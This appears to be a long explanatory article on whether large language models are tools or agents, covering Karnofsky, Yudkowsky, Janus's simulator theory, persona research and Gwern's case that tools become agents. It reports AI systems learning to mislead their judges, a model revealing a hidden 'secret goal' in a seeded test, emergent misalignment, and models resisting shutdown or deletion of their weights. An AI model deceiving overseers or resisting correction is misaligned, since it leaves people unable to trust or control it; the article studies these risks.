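# Are large language models tools or agents? The tool AI debate after GPT-3

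## Karnofsky's 2012 proposal and his later change of mind

The tool AI debate is about what form advanced artificial intelligence will and should take. A tool AI works out answers or plans, displays them, and leaves people to act on them. An agent AI chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out itself. In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used this distinction to argue that general-purpose AI would by default work as a tool, and that people worried about dangerous agents were overlooking this safer design.

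For some years the debate was about hypothetical machines, but large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, gave it a real example. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could translate, summarise, answer questions and write simple programs, although its developers had trained it only to continue text. It produced text only when prompted and then stopped, which looked much like the tool Karnofsky had described. Companies then connected later models to web browsers and code editors and sold them as agents, so both sides could cite the same technology in support of their views. The old position still has adherents. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from a careers charity, lists among the objections to its case that advanced systems will "just be tools controlled by humans".

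A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input text into a probability for every possible next piece of text. In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of writing, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers so that the piece that actually came next at each point would have been slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers give it example dialogues to imitate, collect people's ratings of its answers, and apply reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts at tasks and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores may come from a human judge or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. The 2012 proposal relied on a programmer who could see and separate the steps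 of a program, but no one writes a language model's skills as lines of code at any stage of this training.

### The 2012 essay

Karnofsky wrote as a sceptical funder. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute, a small charity later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute expected future AI to maximise a "utility function", a single score over states of the world, and believed that humanity's survival depended on getting that function right. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend the charity. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent even if the institute built a superintelligence with a formal argument for its safety and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked that argument. His reason was that complex plans usually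 fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. He proposed tool AI as an alternative.

His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. Google Maps does not act to increase any overall quantity, so deceiving users into taking a particular route would serve no purpose.

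Karnofsky generalised the example by describing two programs with the same first step, which is to calculate which action, A, would maximise some quantity P, given an existing set of data D. In the second step, a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions also score well. An agent instead executes A. If the first step is a distinct part of the code, a programmer can choose either version of the second, and Karnofsky thought the steps were separate in most or all modern software. A tool in this sense may search for plans just as thoroughly as an agent does, but it has no instruction to carry them out.

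The essay makes three claims on this basis, and they can come apart.

One of Karnofsky's claims was that general tool AI is possible. It seemed to him that intelligence consists of considering possible actions and scoring them before taking any. If so, a programmer can write software that considers and scores actions without executing them. He called this an intuition and said he was not highly confident in it.

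Karnofsky also argued that tool AI is the default. Practically every program he knew of could run as a tool and usually did, including Google Search, Siri, the chess program Rybka and IBM's quiz-playing system Watson. Watson had acted as an agent on the television show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily display its top candidate answers with a score beside each. This had remained true as software overtook people in new domains, so he thought it natural to picture general AI the same way.

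Karnofsky's last claim is that a tool is safer because it has no motive to mislead. He distinguished it from the "Oracle AI" in the institute's discussions, which was in effect an agent in a box that answered questions because its keepers confined it or had somehow given it a wish to be helpful. A tool may misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but it does not want anything, so users need not expect it to deceive them deliberately. People could also inspect the tool's reasoning, and could use the tool to work out how to build safe agents if they ever wanted any.

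Someone can accept that tools are possible but doubt that they are the default, since developers may not bother to build them even if they can. The safety claim matters most in practice, but it is also the easiest of the three to undermine. We can conclude that a tool has no motive only if the programmer knows what happens in step 1 and has written step 2 as a plain report.

Karnofsky anticipated some replies. Critics had told him that a tool would need to gather data, which is a kind of action. He answered that the program would treat its data as fixed and, if more would help, display a suggestion to collect it. People could automate that step later, once they had watched it work. Others expected AI to become an agent by rewriting its own code. He thought a self-improvement process could stop after a set number of rounds and yield another tool. Some people had also argued that developers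 would choose agents to gain power quickly and outrun their rivals. Karnofsky did not try to refute this. He replied that anyone so reckless would not pause to use the institute's safety theory either, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This answers the institute but does little to support the claim about defaults, because it leaves open that competition would lead developers to build agents instead.

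### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, answered within a few months. He denied that tool AI was simple to build or the obvious way for general AI to develop, but he did not say it was impossible or even the wrong design.

Yudkowsky listed the parts that a general version of Google Maps would need: a way to understand what the user wants, a model of the world that predicts the effects of each action, a method of finding good plans without trying every possible one, and a way to explain the plan it chose. Karnofsky had named these parts without saying how any of them worked. Explaining the plan looks like the easiest part but may be the hardest. A full explanation of why a chess computer recommends a pawn move would be a tree of billions of positions. If a tool proposed a DNA sequence and predicted that the resulting protein would cure cancer, people might be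 unable to check the prediction for themselves.

A programmer could respond by rewarding plans that people understand, but the program would then choose its explanations for their effect on the reader. If it is scored on whether the person ends up with a result they like, a false explanation that leads to that result can score higher than a true one. This is the most damaging part of the reply, because the incentive to mislead returns even though the program only displays plans and never carries them out.

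Yudkowsky asked readers to look for counterexamples to the claim that software works as a tool by default. Computers reallocate memory without a user's permission, cars adjust their own fuel mix, factory robots move without first suggesting the movement to a worker, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the software that talks to them and forget the rest, and in much of the rest human approval is not worth the effort. Earlier thinkers had not seen tool AI as the obvious answer either. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of the field, had not proposed it, and the leading textbook discussed the risks of AI without mentioning it.

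In the comments, Karnofsky pointed out that ordinary software had often made strange calculations understandable. His example was Google Maps, which does not work out routes as a driver does but gives directions that drivers can follow. Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps is nowhere near as complex as the human brain. He suggested a different comparison, the winning entry in Netflix's million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, which blended 107 algorithms, and said that it would be far harder to work out why it made its predictions. Later developments in the field have supported Yudkowsky on this narrow point. A modern language model contains billions of numbers, and nobody has built a display that lays out its reasoning the way a map lays out a route.

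### The revision of 2016

By September 2016 Karnofsky was helping to lead Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, and had gone from doubting that AI risk deserved money to directing money towards it. Karnofsky (2016) summarised this change in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. He explained what became of the tool idea in a longer personal document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

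The distinction between tools and agents was also Karnofsky's best guess at why almost nobody with relevant expertise endorsed the institute's warnings about advanced AI. He had assumed that experts had a strong counterargument and were not bothering to state it. Friends in technical fields often found the tool idea intuitive, while none of the institute's supporters he spoke to could explain to his satisfaction why agents were likely. So he came to suspect that the tool idea was the missing counterargument.

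After Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people in machine learning, he stopped believing that their colleagues had worked-out reasons for dismissing the risks. Most were uninterested or afraid of looking unserious. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, whose message Karnofsky thought was very close to the institute's. He had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan the book, but it drew a great deal of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that aligning machines' goals with human values was a problem. Karnofsky saw none of the researchers who objected to the book using anything like the tool-agent distinction, so he thought it less likely that the distinction mattered at all.

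The researchers' silence is weak evidence about tools and agents, because they had hardly thought about the question and so could neither endorse nor refute the distinction. It mainly undermines Karnofsky's theory of what they privately believed. His second reason for changing his mind concerned the technology. Reinforcement learning, as he now understood it, might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Both it and deep learning, the training of large neural networks, also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a program reaches its results. He had recognised both possibilities in 2012 but had thought them unlikely.

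These technical points weaken the three claims to different degrees. If agents are easier to build, tools are no longer the default. If programs are opaque, people can't inspect the machine's reasoning, which they were supposed to be able to do before trusting a tool. Whether a general tool is possible remains open. In the Open Philanthropy document, Karnofsky wrote that he still saw some potential in the approach but now saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible. The essayist Gwern went further the same year in a rebuttal whose title gives its conclusion, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016).

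### Aims and limited AI

Karnofsky returned to the matter with a different vocabulary in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, a late 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He asked whether a system has an "aim", meaning that it makes calculations, choices and plans selected to bring about a particular kind of state. His simplest example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. It works out where each move might lead and how the move might fit into a longer plan, and it favors moves that belong to the plans more likely to end in checkmate. It need not desire checkmate in any human sense.

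He then imagined a more capable Siri that can use a web browser and has limited permission to spend its owner's money. The owner asks it for a great television at a great price. Like a chess computer, this assistant is playing a kind of game, but it has many more possible moves. It can email sellers and negotiate, and it might mislead them if that lowered the price. It can also write and run code, including code that exploits a security flaw. Karnofsky expected the makers of a shopping assistant to notice such behavior and stop it, but he used the example to show that an AI could deceive people without malice, simply because deception helped it reach its goal.

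In 2012 Karnofsky listed a chess program and Siri as examples of tools. Ten years later he used a chess program as his model of a system with an aim, and a descendant of Siri to show how an aim could become dangerous. Chess programs had not changed in kind, but he was now asking about a different part of how they work. His earlier distinction depended on whether the machine displays or executes its answer (step 2), whereas an aim concerns how the machine selects that answer (step 1).

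Karnofsky argued that modern AI systems develop aims because of how developers train them. Developers let a system try things, reward the attempts that turn out well, and repeat. Because they reward results and leave the method open, training favours any method that gets results. A system that only answers questions, which is a pure tool by the 2012 definition, can be trained this way too. A person asks it questions, rewards answers that seem honest and accurate, and penalises those that do not. Sooner or later, that person will be wrong about the facts. Karnofsky imagined a system telling him, with good evidence, that his essay on relations between the sexes before agriculture was mistaken. If he defensively marked that answer as bad, he would be training the system to tell him what he already believed.

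Two rules could now produce good ratings. The intended one is to answer truthfully, and the unintended one is to work out what the judge will believe and say that. Both do equally well when the judge is right, but the second does better when the judge is wrong, so a long training run favours it. Adding a panel of auditors improves the judging, but it also rewards any answer that fools the panel. Karnofsky cited a small real case in which a robot being trained to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

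Karnofsky's argument assumed very capable systems, developers who keep pushing them towards more ambitious tasks, and no specific measures against the problem. The robot shows that training can reward an appearance, but it isn't evidence about a machine that understands its judges. Within these limits, however, he had found a reason to reject his own third claim. A machine that only displays answers can acquire something that works like a motive to mislead, because its answers are scored. Yudkowsky had made nearly the same point about explanations ten years earlier.

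Karnofsky kept one part of the tool idea, the hope of getting useful work from something less than a full agent. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, published on Cold Takes, he called this "limited AI". Developers might leave certain kinds of information out of a system's training. They might make it short-sighted, so that its aims cover only the next few hours and it gains nothing by behaving well now to seize power later. They might also make it narrow, able to help with research but ignorant of human psychology, or unambitious, with aims it can satisfy easily.

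His clearest illustration compares two ways of training a system to program. Developers can reward it for writing the code that a particular person would write in its situation, or for writing whatever code achieves goal X, including code far better than any person could produce. The second approach encourages the system to use any method that works, while the first leaves much less room for surprising methods or for ambitions of the system's own. This difference in what the training rewards doesn't match the old distinction between displaying and executing, because both approaches produce code that a person might read or a computer might run at once.

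The contrast also fits the stages of language model training fairly well. Pretraining rewards a network for predicting what somebody wrote, which is close to imitating a person, while reinforcement learning on whether a program passes its tests is close to rewarding whatever achieves X.

Karnofsky did not expect the limits to last on their own. In a competitive world, he guessed, people would get more done, and faster, by rewarding results, and systems without limits would eventually be more powerful and useful. Limited systems might still achieve a lot. Developers could combine them, for instance by having a slow system weigh hundreds of possibilities for each line of code and training a quick one to imitate its choices, though the combination might be more dangerous than any single system in it. With luck, limited systems could do enough safety research to make their unlimited successors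 safe. But they could also speed up research on making AI more capable, so the outcome would depend on how cautious the leading developers chose to be. In 2012 Karnofsky had expected safety to come with the normal way of writing software, but by 2022 he was describing it as something developers would have to choose, probably at a competitive disadvantage.

Karnofsky continued along this line in later interviews, but said less about tools and more about training. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he complained that companies were building powerful systems without much insight into whether those systems had goals, or what the goals would be. Karnofsky, who now works at the AI company Anthropic, where his wife is president, discussed each stage of training in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (July 2025). He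 said that if developers only ever trained models to predict the next word, there would be basically no reason to expect them to seek power. He noted that Nate Soares of MIRI disagreed, holding that such a model would either never reach human-level intelligence or have to acquire power-seeking motives on the way.

Karnofsky thought reinforcement learning brings in some of the danger, but less than one might fear while the tasks are short and have clear outputs. A model may learn to fake a sign of success without learning that deceiving people and accumulating resources is useful. He expected the tasks to get longer, however. The argument for worry that moved him most was that people will eventually want AI for open-ended jobs, such as making money by any means, and will reward it for quick results. He also doubted the belief, common among people who worry about AI, that intelligence means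 maximising some quantity in the world. He observed that capable people do not look more like maximisers than other people do. That doubt goes back to 2012, when he complained that the institute simply assumed a central utility function.

Karnofsky was puzzled by the closest thing to power-seeking observed so far, such as models resisting being shut off, because he could find little in their training that would teach it. One of the leading theories he had heard was that the models were playing a role. They have learned from human writing how both helpful assistants and villainous machines talk, and a small hint may make them switch from one to the other. Karnofsky thought this ought to be fairly easy to fix. A program that switches characters in this way is hard to classify as either a tool or an agent under his 2012 distinction.

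## The view that language models are simulators, neither tools nor agents

People who had spent time with GPT-3 already knew how easily it switched characters. In September 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the pseudonymous researcher Janus published an essay, "Simulators", that treated this as the central fact about language models. Earlier writers had sorted possible AIs into agents, oracles and tools, and Janus thought GPT was none of these. The essay is mainly about base models, so whether it fits the assistants people now use is a separate question.

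### How a predictor produces characters

A base model estimates P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ), the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. A simple program samples one token from those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. Repeating this step produces longer text. Only the text carries over from one step to the next, so the model continues whatever situation the text describes.

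Suppose a model is continuing a scene in which Mara wants at least £9,000 for her boat and Tom has sworn to pay no more than £7,000. When it is Tom's turn to speak, the likely continuations are things a reluctant buyer would say, so the model might write a complaint about the hull. Once that complaint is part of the text, the likely continuations are a seller's replies, and the next line may defend the hull and hold the price. The same network writes both sides and has no preference between them, because nothing in its training made a sale at £9,000 score better than one at £7,000. If the story has been heading towards a storm, the model may even write that the boat sinks, which neither character wants.

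Janus called the model a simulator and the things that appear in its text simulacra. Mara and Tom are simulacra with goals, and the storm is one without any. The essay compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern everything a student does in an exam. If the student fails, that is evidence about what the student knows, not about the laws of physics. Similarly, a model that gives a stupid answer may only have been continuing a text in which a stupid answer was likely.

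Janus drew a general claim from this, the "prediction orthogonality thesis". Nick Bostrom had argued that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal. Janus's version is that a model trained to predict can simulate agents that pursue any goal, with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. Improving the model's predictions does not necessarily make the negotiators it simulates more skilled, because it also learns to simulate bad negotiators more accurately.

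The reason is the way pretraining scores the model. The penalty for each token is −log P(the token that actually came next), and on average it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. If sellers in Mara's position accept six times out of ten, the model does best by giving acceptance a probability of 0.6. A system trying to bring about a sale would write the acceptance every time. Pretraining text also exists before the model sees it, so the model's output never changes what it sees next, and it has no chance to learn to control the consequences of its output. This argument assumes that training produces a model that only predicts. Janus stated that assumption but left open how to test it.

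Some readers objected to the word "simulator", which suggests that the model works by running the process behind the text forwards in time. They pointed to a document that gives a hash, a scrambled code computed from a string, and then the string itself. The writer started with the string, so imitating the writer's steps would not help a model that has to predict the string from the hash. Defenders replied that the theory describes the generated text, which develops step by step according to a rule the model has learned, and does not imply that the network contains a miniature world. This reading avoids the objection but tells us less about what happens inside the network.

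### Why the older categories fit badly

The philosopher David Chalmers had made a similar point soon after GPT-3 appeared. He thought it did not look much like an agent because it seemed to have no goals beyond completing text. He compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents, or an engine that can drive them. Janus agreed, and rejected the suggestion that GPT is an agent whose one goal is to predict text well. Such an agent would try to make its text easier to predict and would resist being switched off, but pretraining does not encourage either behavior.

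An oracle is supposed to give true answers, but pretraining rewards realistic text. A model may follow a question with a wrong answer, if people usually get that question wrong, or with a list of further questions. Janus cited a user who got the correct answer to a question only after telling the model to simulate a super-intelligent version of itself.

Janus conceded in the essay that GPT resembles a tool from the outside, because people use it for jobs such as drafting an essay. But Janus defined a tool as something that is built for one specific task and acts only on command, with Google Maps again as the example. Nobody had trained GPT for any particular job, so being useful as a tool was one of many things it could do.

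This definition is narrower than Karnofsky's, which allowed for a general tool and which GPT-3 outwardly met. However, Karnofsky's tool first calculates which option best serves a stated purpose, whereas a base model asked for a route writes whatever would probably follow that request in a document. If the document is about a con artist giving directions to a tourist, honest directions would be a poor prediction. The simulator view therefore supports Karnofsky's claim that the machine need not have a motive to mislead, but makes that claim much less reassuring, because the model can produce a character who has such a motive, and the user reads what that character writes.

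### What changes after post-training

ChatGPT seemed to be a different kind of system, since it answered questions and followed instructions reliably. The blogger Scott Alexander at first thought it had stopped simulating and become something like an oracle or an agent. He later concluded that it was still a simulator, and that post-training had merely confined it to one character, the helpful, harmless and honest Assistant. On this account, ChatGPT says it is an AI because its trainers rewarded it for saying so. The statement happens to be true, but it is no more sincere than a claim to be Darth Vader would be, which the trainers could have rewarded instead.

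Alexander thought that a pure simulator was fairly safe but that a simulated agent might not be, because a character trained to be helpful could decide to seize power in order to help more people. He also wondered whether anyone could use these unusually passive systems to guard against dangerous agents, and remarked that this was the tool AI argument again.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds gave the idea a more academic form in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They proposed describing chatbots as playing roles, so that people could use everyday words such as "deceive" without implying that the model has human traits it lacks. They applied this description to cases where chatbots seem to deceive or seem self-aware.

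Post-training removes one argument for the theory, that a model has no consequences to learn about, because reinforcement learning scores the model's own output. Janus had said that reinforcement learning produces agents by default, and had listed its effect on pretrained simulators as an open question.

In 2023, writers drawing on theories of the brain as a prediction machine argued separately that even a model trained only on prediction may not stay a passive observer. Suppose a model finds an unusually clear way to explain a formula. Many users repeat the explanation in articles, which enter the training data of the next model. If that model already contains the same way of explaining the formula, it predicts the articles well, and training reinforces that explanation. Its prediction error is lower partly because the earlier model changed what people write. Live access to the internet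 or continuous training would speed up this loop.

The feedback loop runs through the outside world, and training keeps whatever predicted well. Proponents of this argument did not claim that the model wants to influence anyone or becomes an agent with a goal and a plan. They were confident that a model's text affects the world, but called their account of where tighter feedback would lead speculative.

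In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), Asvin G. and Jack Lindsey reported that post-trained models are better than base models at telling when they are producing text as the Assistant and when they are only reading it. The sign is a change in entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy fell sharply when the preceding text was the model's own, and rose when the researchers inserted an opening that departed from the topic the model had been heading for. A pure simulator should treat its own words like anyone else's, so the strict form of Janus's theory does not describe these models.

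### Anthropic's persona selection model

A looser form of the theory has fared better. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, proposes that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many personas and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the way to predict what an AI assistant will do is to ask what that character would do. A plainer summary, Anthropic's *persona selection model*, describes the trained Assistant as still an enacted, human-like persona, but a more tailored one.

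A version posted to an online forum, *the persona selection model*, includes a more formal statement. A base model holds many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. When developers train it to give output y to input x, hypotheses that predicted y gain weight and the others lose it. This is Bayes' rule:

P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, persona) × P(persona)

What a model learns from an example therefore depends on what sort of character would have behaved that way.

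The most striking evidence comes from how models generalise. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests. It then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming. This broader change did not appear when the training used the same code but the requests asked for it to be insecure. Marks and colleagues explain both results by what the examples imply about the writer. Someone who adds a security flaw unasked is probably malicious or careless of others, while someone who writes one on request is following instructions.

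In a behavioural test, Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and started its private reasoning for it with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal. The model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, planned to keep this hidden, and then gave the user a harmless answer. Paperclips are the stock example in stories about AI takeover, and the researchers found it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training had encouraged that goal. More likely, the model drew on those stories for the most familiar secret an AI character could have. The test does not show that Claude has any such goal in normal use, since the researchers had already supplied the idea that it had a secret one.

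In interpretability work on GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a method that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, to compare versions of the model that had become broadly misaligned. They found a "toxic persona" feature that made the bad behaviour more common when strengthened and rarer when suppressed. The same feature was active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary documents, so the training that caused the misalignment seems to have drawn out a type of character the network had already learned.

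A forum reader objected that *the persona selection model* was mostly explaining results after the fact. Far more programmers are incompetent than malicious, the reader argued, so the theory could also have explained the insecure code leaving the model's character unchanged. A co-author replied that the flaws in the training examples looked deliberate, since they were inserted for no apparent reason. He also pointed to a model trained to use archaic bird names, which began answering as if it lived in the nineteenth century and gave the number of American states as 38. The critic admitted that this was harder to explain away. The complaint about method is still valid, however, and predictions made in advance would be better evidence.

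Marks and colleagues left open whether the Assistant character accounts for everything an AI assistant does. At one extreme is what they call the operating system view, in which the network is a neutral engine and any goals belong to the character it runs. At the other extreme, the network is an alien creature (a "shoggoth", after H. P. Lovecraft's monsters) that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. In an intermediate view, a simple learned mechanism called a router chooses which persona to present.

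The router matters for Karnofsky's claim about motives. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to present an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the subject came up, and Bob would honestly say that he did not know. With Bob, the user would be just as misinformed, although no character had a motive to deceive.

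In one experiment, researchers wrote a user's message offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless probability problem if a coin landed heads, and a request for help poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 variants the model consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model stayed near 50 per cent. The preferences of the Assistant, the character the model plays, had affected text written in the user's voice. The experiment does not settle whether the network acquired those preferences itself or the character's traits carried over into everything the network writes.

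The answer may also change as training changes. Networks can learn superhuman chess and Go by reinforcement learning alone, with no human characters to draw on, so agency is possible without a persona. Marks and colleagues expected much larger post-training runs to leave more room for such agency, but their impression was that persona theory had not become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* is more pessimistic, calling the theory an incomplete account of both present and future AI and a risky basis for a safety plan.

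### Role-play or self-modelling

In the persona selection model, the Assistant is one of many possible characters. Chalmers disputed this in a 2026 exchange with Lindsey on Twitter, arguing that Claude "realizes" the Assistant rather than role-playing it. Lindsey asked what Claude is doing when it continues a transcript in which John F. Kennedy gives his year of birth. It seems odd to say that the model realizes Kennedy, but if it is only playing him, some further fact must make the Assistant different.

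*Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, an essay written in response, argues that the Assistant differs from a simulated Kennedy in how well its beliefs about itself match what it encounters. A simulated Kennedy cannot sign a cheque or telephone his wife, and he would notice that he knows nearly every programming language, which does not fit what he believes about himself. A system that believes it is an AI assistant expects to find users and Python interpreters, and does. The Assistant is therefore a much more accurate self-model (the system's representation of what it is), and training that involves acting and seeing the results should favour accurate self-models. The essay grants that developers can choose many traits freely, such as the name Claude. But it predicts that if they told a model it was Kennedy and then trained it on many coding tasks, they would struggle to produce a system that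 still believed it was a president in the 1960s.

Nobody has reported that experiment. A commenter also pointed out that a model could know that it is a language model and still predict what a confused Kennedy would say, so pressure towards accuracy need not favour the Assistant character. That reply is fair for a single prompt but weaker for long training on real tasks, where a model that acted on Kennedy's beliefs would keep making mistakes.

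Two studies from 2026 suggest that the Assistant has a special position among the personas a model can adopt. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct summarise 30 news articles in the voice of each of 22 personas, then asked it, in each voice, which summaries it had written. As the plain Assistant, it claimed 89 per cent of the librarian's summaries and 5 per cent of the pirate's. For distinctive voices such as the pirate and the dragon, the best predictor of a claim was how much less surprising the text was under that persona than under the Assistant. No other persona worked as well as the point of comparison across these voices. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model, but if all personas were equal, there would be no reason for the Assistant to be the best baseline.

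*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal features of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, when it answered normally as the Assistant, played an assigned role such as a teacher or a dog, and wrote a story. At the early, middle and late layers examined, the Assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the assigned roles, but only 1, 7 and 4 with the stories. So a user who tells a chatbot to be Kennedy probably gets the Assistant playing Kennedy, while a Kennedy in a story is closer to the independent simulacrum that Janus described. The study did not test Lindsey's transcript, which falls somewhere between these cases.

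Chalmers has since described what users talk to as a quasi-agent, which has quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires but is less than a full agent. *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* identifies this quasi-agent with a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than with the model itself. If this is right, copies of the same network in two conversations are different quasi-agents.

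What a model takes "I" to refer to can change what it does. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models on statements about what "I" refers to. One version learned that it was its weights, the numbers that make up the network. Others learned that they were a single running process, a family of models, a goal or a set of preferences. The training text contained no wishes or value judgments. The researchers then asked each version to approve or reject various changes. The version that identified with its weights rejected their deletion 45 percentage points more often than the original models did, and the one that identified with its running process rejected termination 52 points more often. Resistance to other changes mostly fell.

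These were choices in written scenarios, and they give some support to both sides. Developers could install five incompatible selves with the same method, as one would expect if the self is a character they select. But the selected self then guided decisions in situations the training did not cover. The version that identified with its weights accepted being shut down and replaced 74 per cent of the time when an identical copy would carry on, and 18 per cent of the time when the replacement was an unrelated model. Hao and Ho's results also suggest a possible answer to Karnofsky's puzzle about models that resist being switched off, since a model that has learned only what it is may then act to protect that identity.

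## The argument that tools become agents, and how language models did

Whatever character a language model adopts, it can only write about doing things until somebody connects its output to other software. Karnofsky expected people to leave out that connection by default. Gwern's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argued that they would add it, because users and developers want systems that act, which are more useful to them than systems that only advise. The essay makes an economic argument, that keeping a person involved is costly, and a separate argument about intelligence, that acting improves a system's answers.

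### The cost of waiting for a person

Suppose a job has ten steps, and each step takes one minute of AI work and one minute for a person to approve. The job takes 20 minutes, or 10 without the approvals. If developers make the AI ten times faster, the job takes 11 minutes with the approvals and 1 without them. So as the AI gets faster, keeping a person in the process slows the job by a larger factor, which rises from two to eleven in this example.

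Gwern applied Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to high-frequency trading. Under this law, if a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each trading decision, p is one half, so even an infinitely fast AI could only double the trading program's current speed. A firm with that limit would lose to its rivals.

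Human approval might still be worth the delay if it prevented mistakes. Gwern doubted that it would do so for long. He cited "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the human players mainly picked among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

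The arithmetic above leaves out the time lost to errors. With the fast AI, approval adds ten minutes to each job. If an unnoticed mistake takes an hour to repair, approval saves time overall when it prevents such a mistake in more than one job out of six. Gwern accepted that regulation and the fear of rare disasters might slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but thought there would always be pressure to adopt them. The argument is therefore a better guide to the direction of change than to its timing. We should expect people to stop requiring approval first where mistakes are rare or easy to undo, as they often are in programming.

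Gwern also questioned Karnofsky's main example, Google Maps. Drivers follow the routes it displays, which changes the traffic, and Google presumably tests versions of the app to see which ones people use most. Gwern concluded that Google Maps might be a "secret agent" with a hidden goal. This fairly describes the whole business, including its staff and experiments, but it doesn't show that the route planner inside does more than the plain calculation Karnofsky described.

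A short forum post, *Tools want to become agents*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Suppose someone asks a tool AI for the best plan that uses the resources they have. The AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may well be to let it carry out the work. The AI has only displayed an answer, as a tool should, but a user who follows the plan ends up with an agent.

### How acting improves the answers

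Gwern put more weight on the argument about intelligence, which is that a system that can choose what to compute, look up or test should learn more than one that learns from whatever data it is given.

For example, suppose a system has to find the temperature at which a material fails, somewhere in a range of 1,000 degrees. It needs roughly a thousand tests at random temperatures to narrow the answer to about one degree. If it chooses the temperatures itself, it can start in the middle and rule out half the remaining range with each test, so ten tests are enough. Gwern cited the general result from research on active learning, in which a program selects its own examples. For simple problems like this, active learning reduces the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε).

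Some knowledge is almost impossible to get without acting. A dataset of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a program could not learn to grip from it. A robot that tries its best guess, sees what happens and tries again can improve. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in records of human games, then surpassed the best human players by playing against itself. Programs that had studied only human games could respond badly to moves so poor that no person would play them, because the records contained no examples.

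However, Gwern counted many things as actions, including a network giving more weight to one part of an image, spending longer on a hard question, or adjusting the settings of its own training. None of these affects anything outside the computer, and a tool in Karnofsky's sense could do all of them and still only display the result. The argument bears on the 2012 dispute only where the useful action reaches the outside world, as a web search or a laboratory test does. For those cases, Karnofsky answered that the tool would display a suggestion to collect more data. In the temperature example, this means stopping ten times for a person to run a test, which causes the delay described in the economic argument.

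Gwern also offered what the essay calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, in which case it behaves exactly like a tool. An agent can therefore do everything a tool can, so its best option is never worse than the tool's and can be better where acting helps.

Gwern stated two substantial assumptions behind the proof. The agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting, and it must look far enough ahead for the benefits of exploring to outweigh the losses. The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but developers have to use the systems their training produces, and an agent has more to learn. Gwern conceded that reinforcement learning is "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" and may need far more computation. The proof also ranks systems only by performance,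 and an agent that could have held back but didn't may do damage that a tool could not do by itself.

Language models have confirmed part of this argument. They acquired most of their general knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text, which is much closer to the tool side than Gwern's essay suggests. Developers then improved the trained models with reinforcement learning, in the same order as with AlphaGo. Gwern later added a note about the worry that a tool's internal planning might start to behave like an agent. Gwern wrote that this had seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3, trained only on prediction, proved so good at imitating agents.

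### How a scaffold turns text into action

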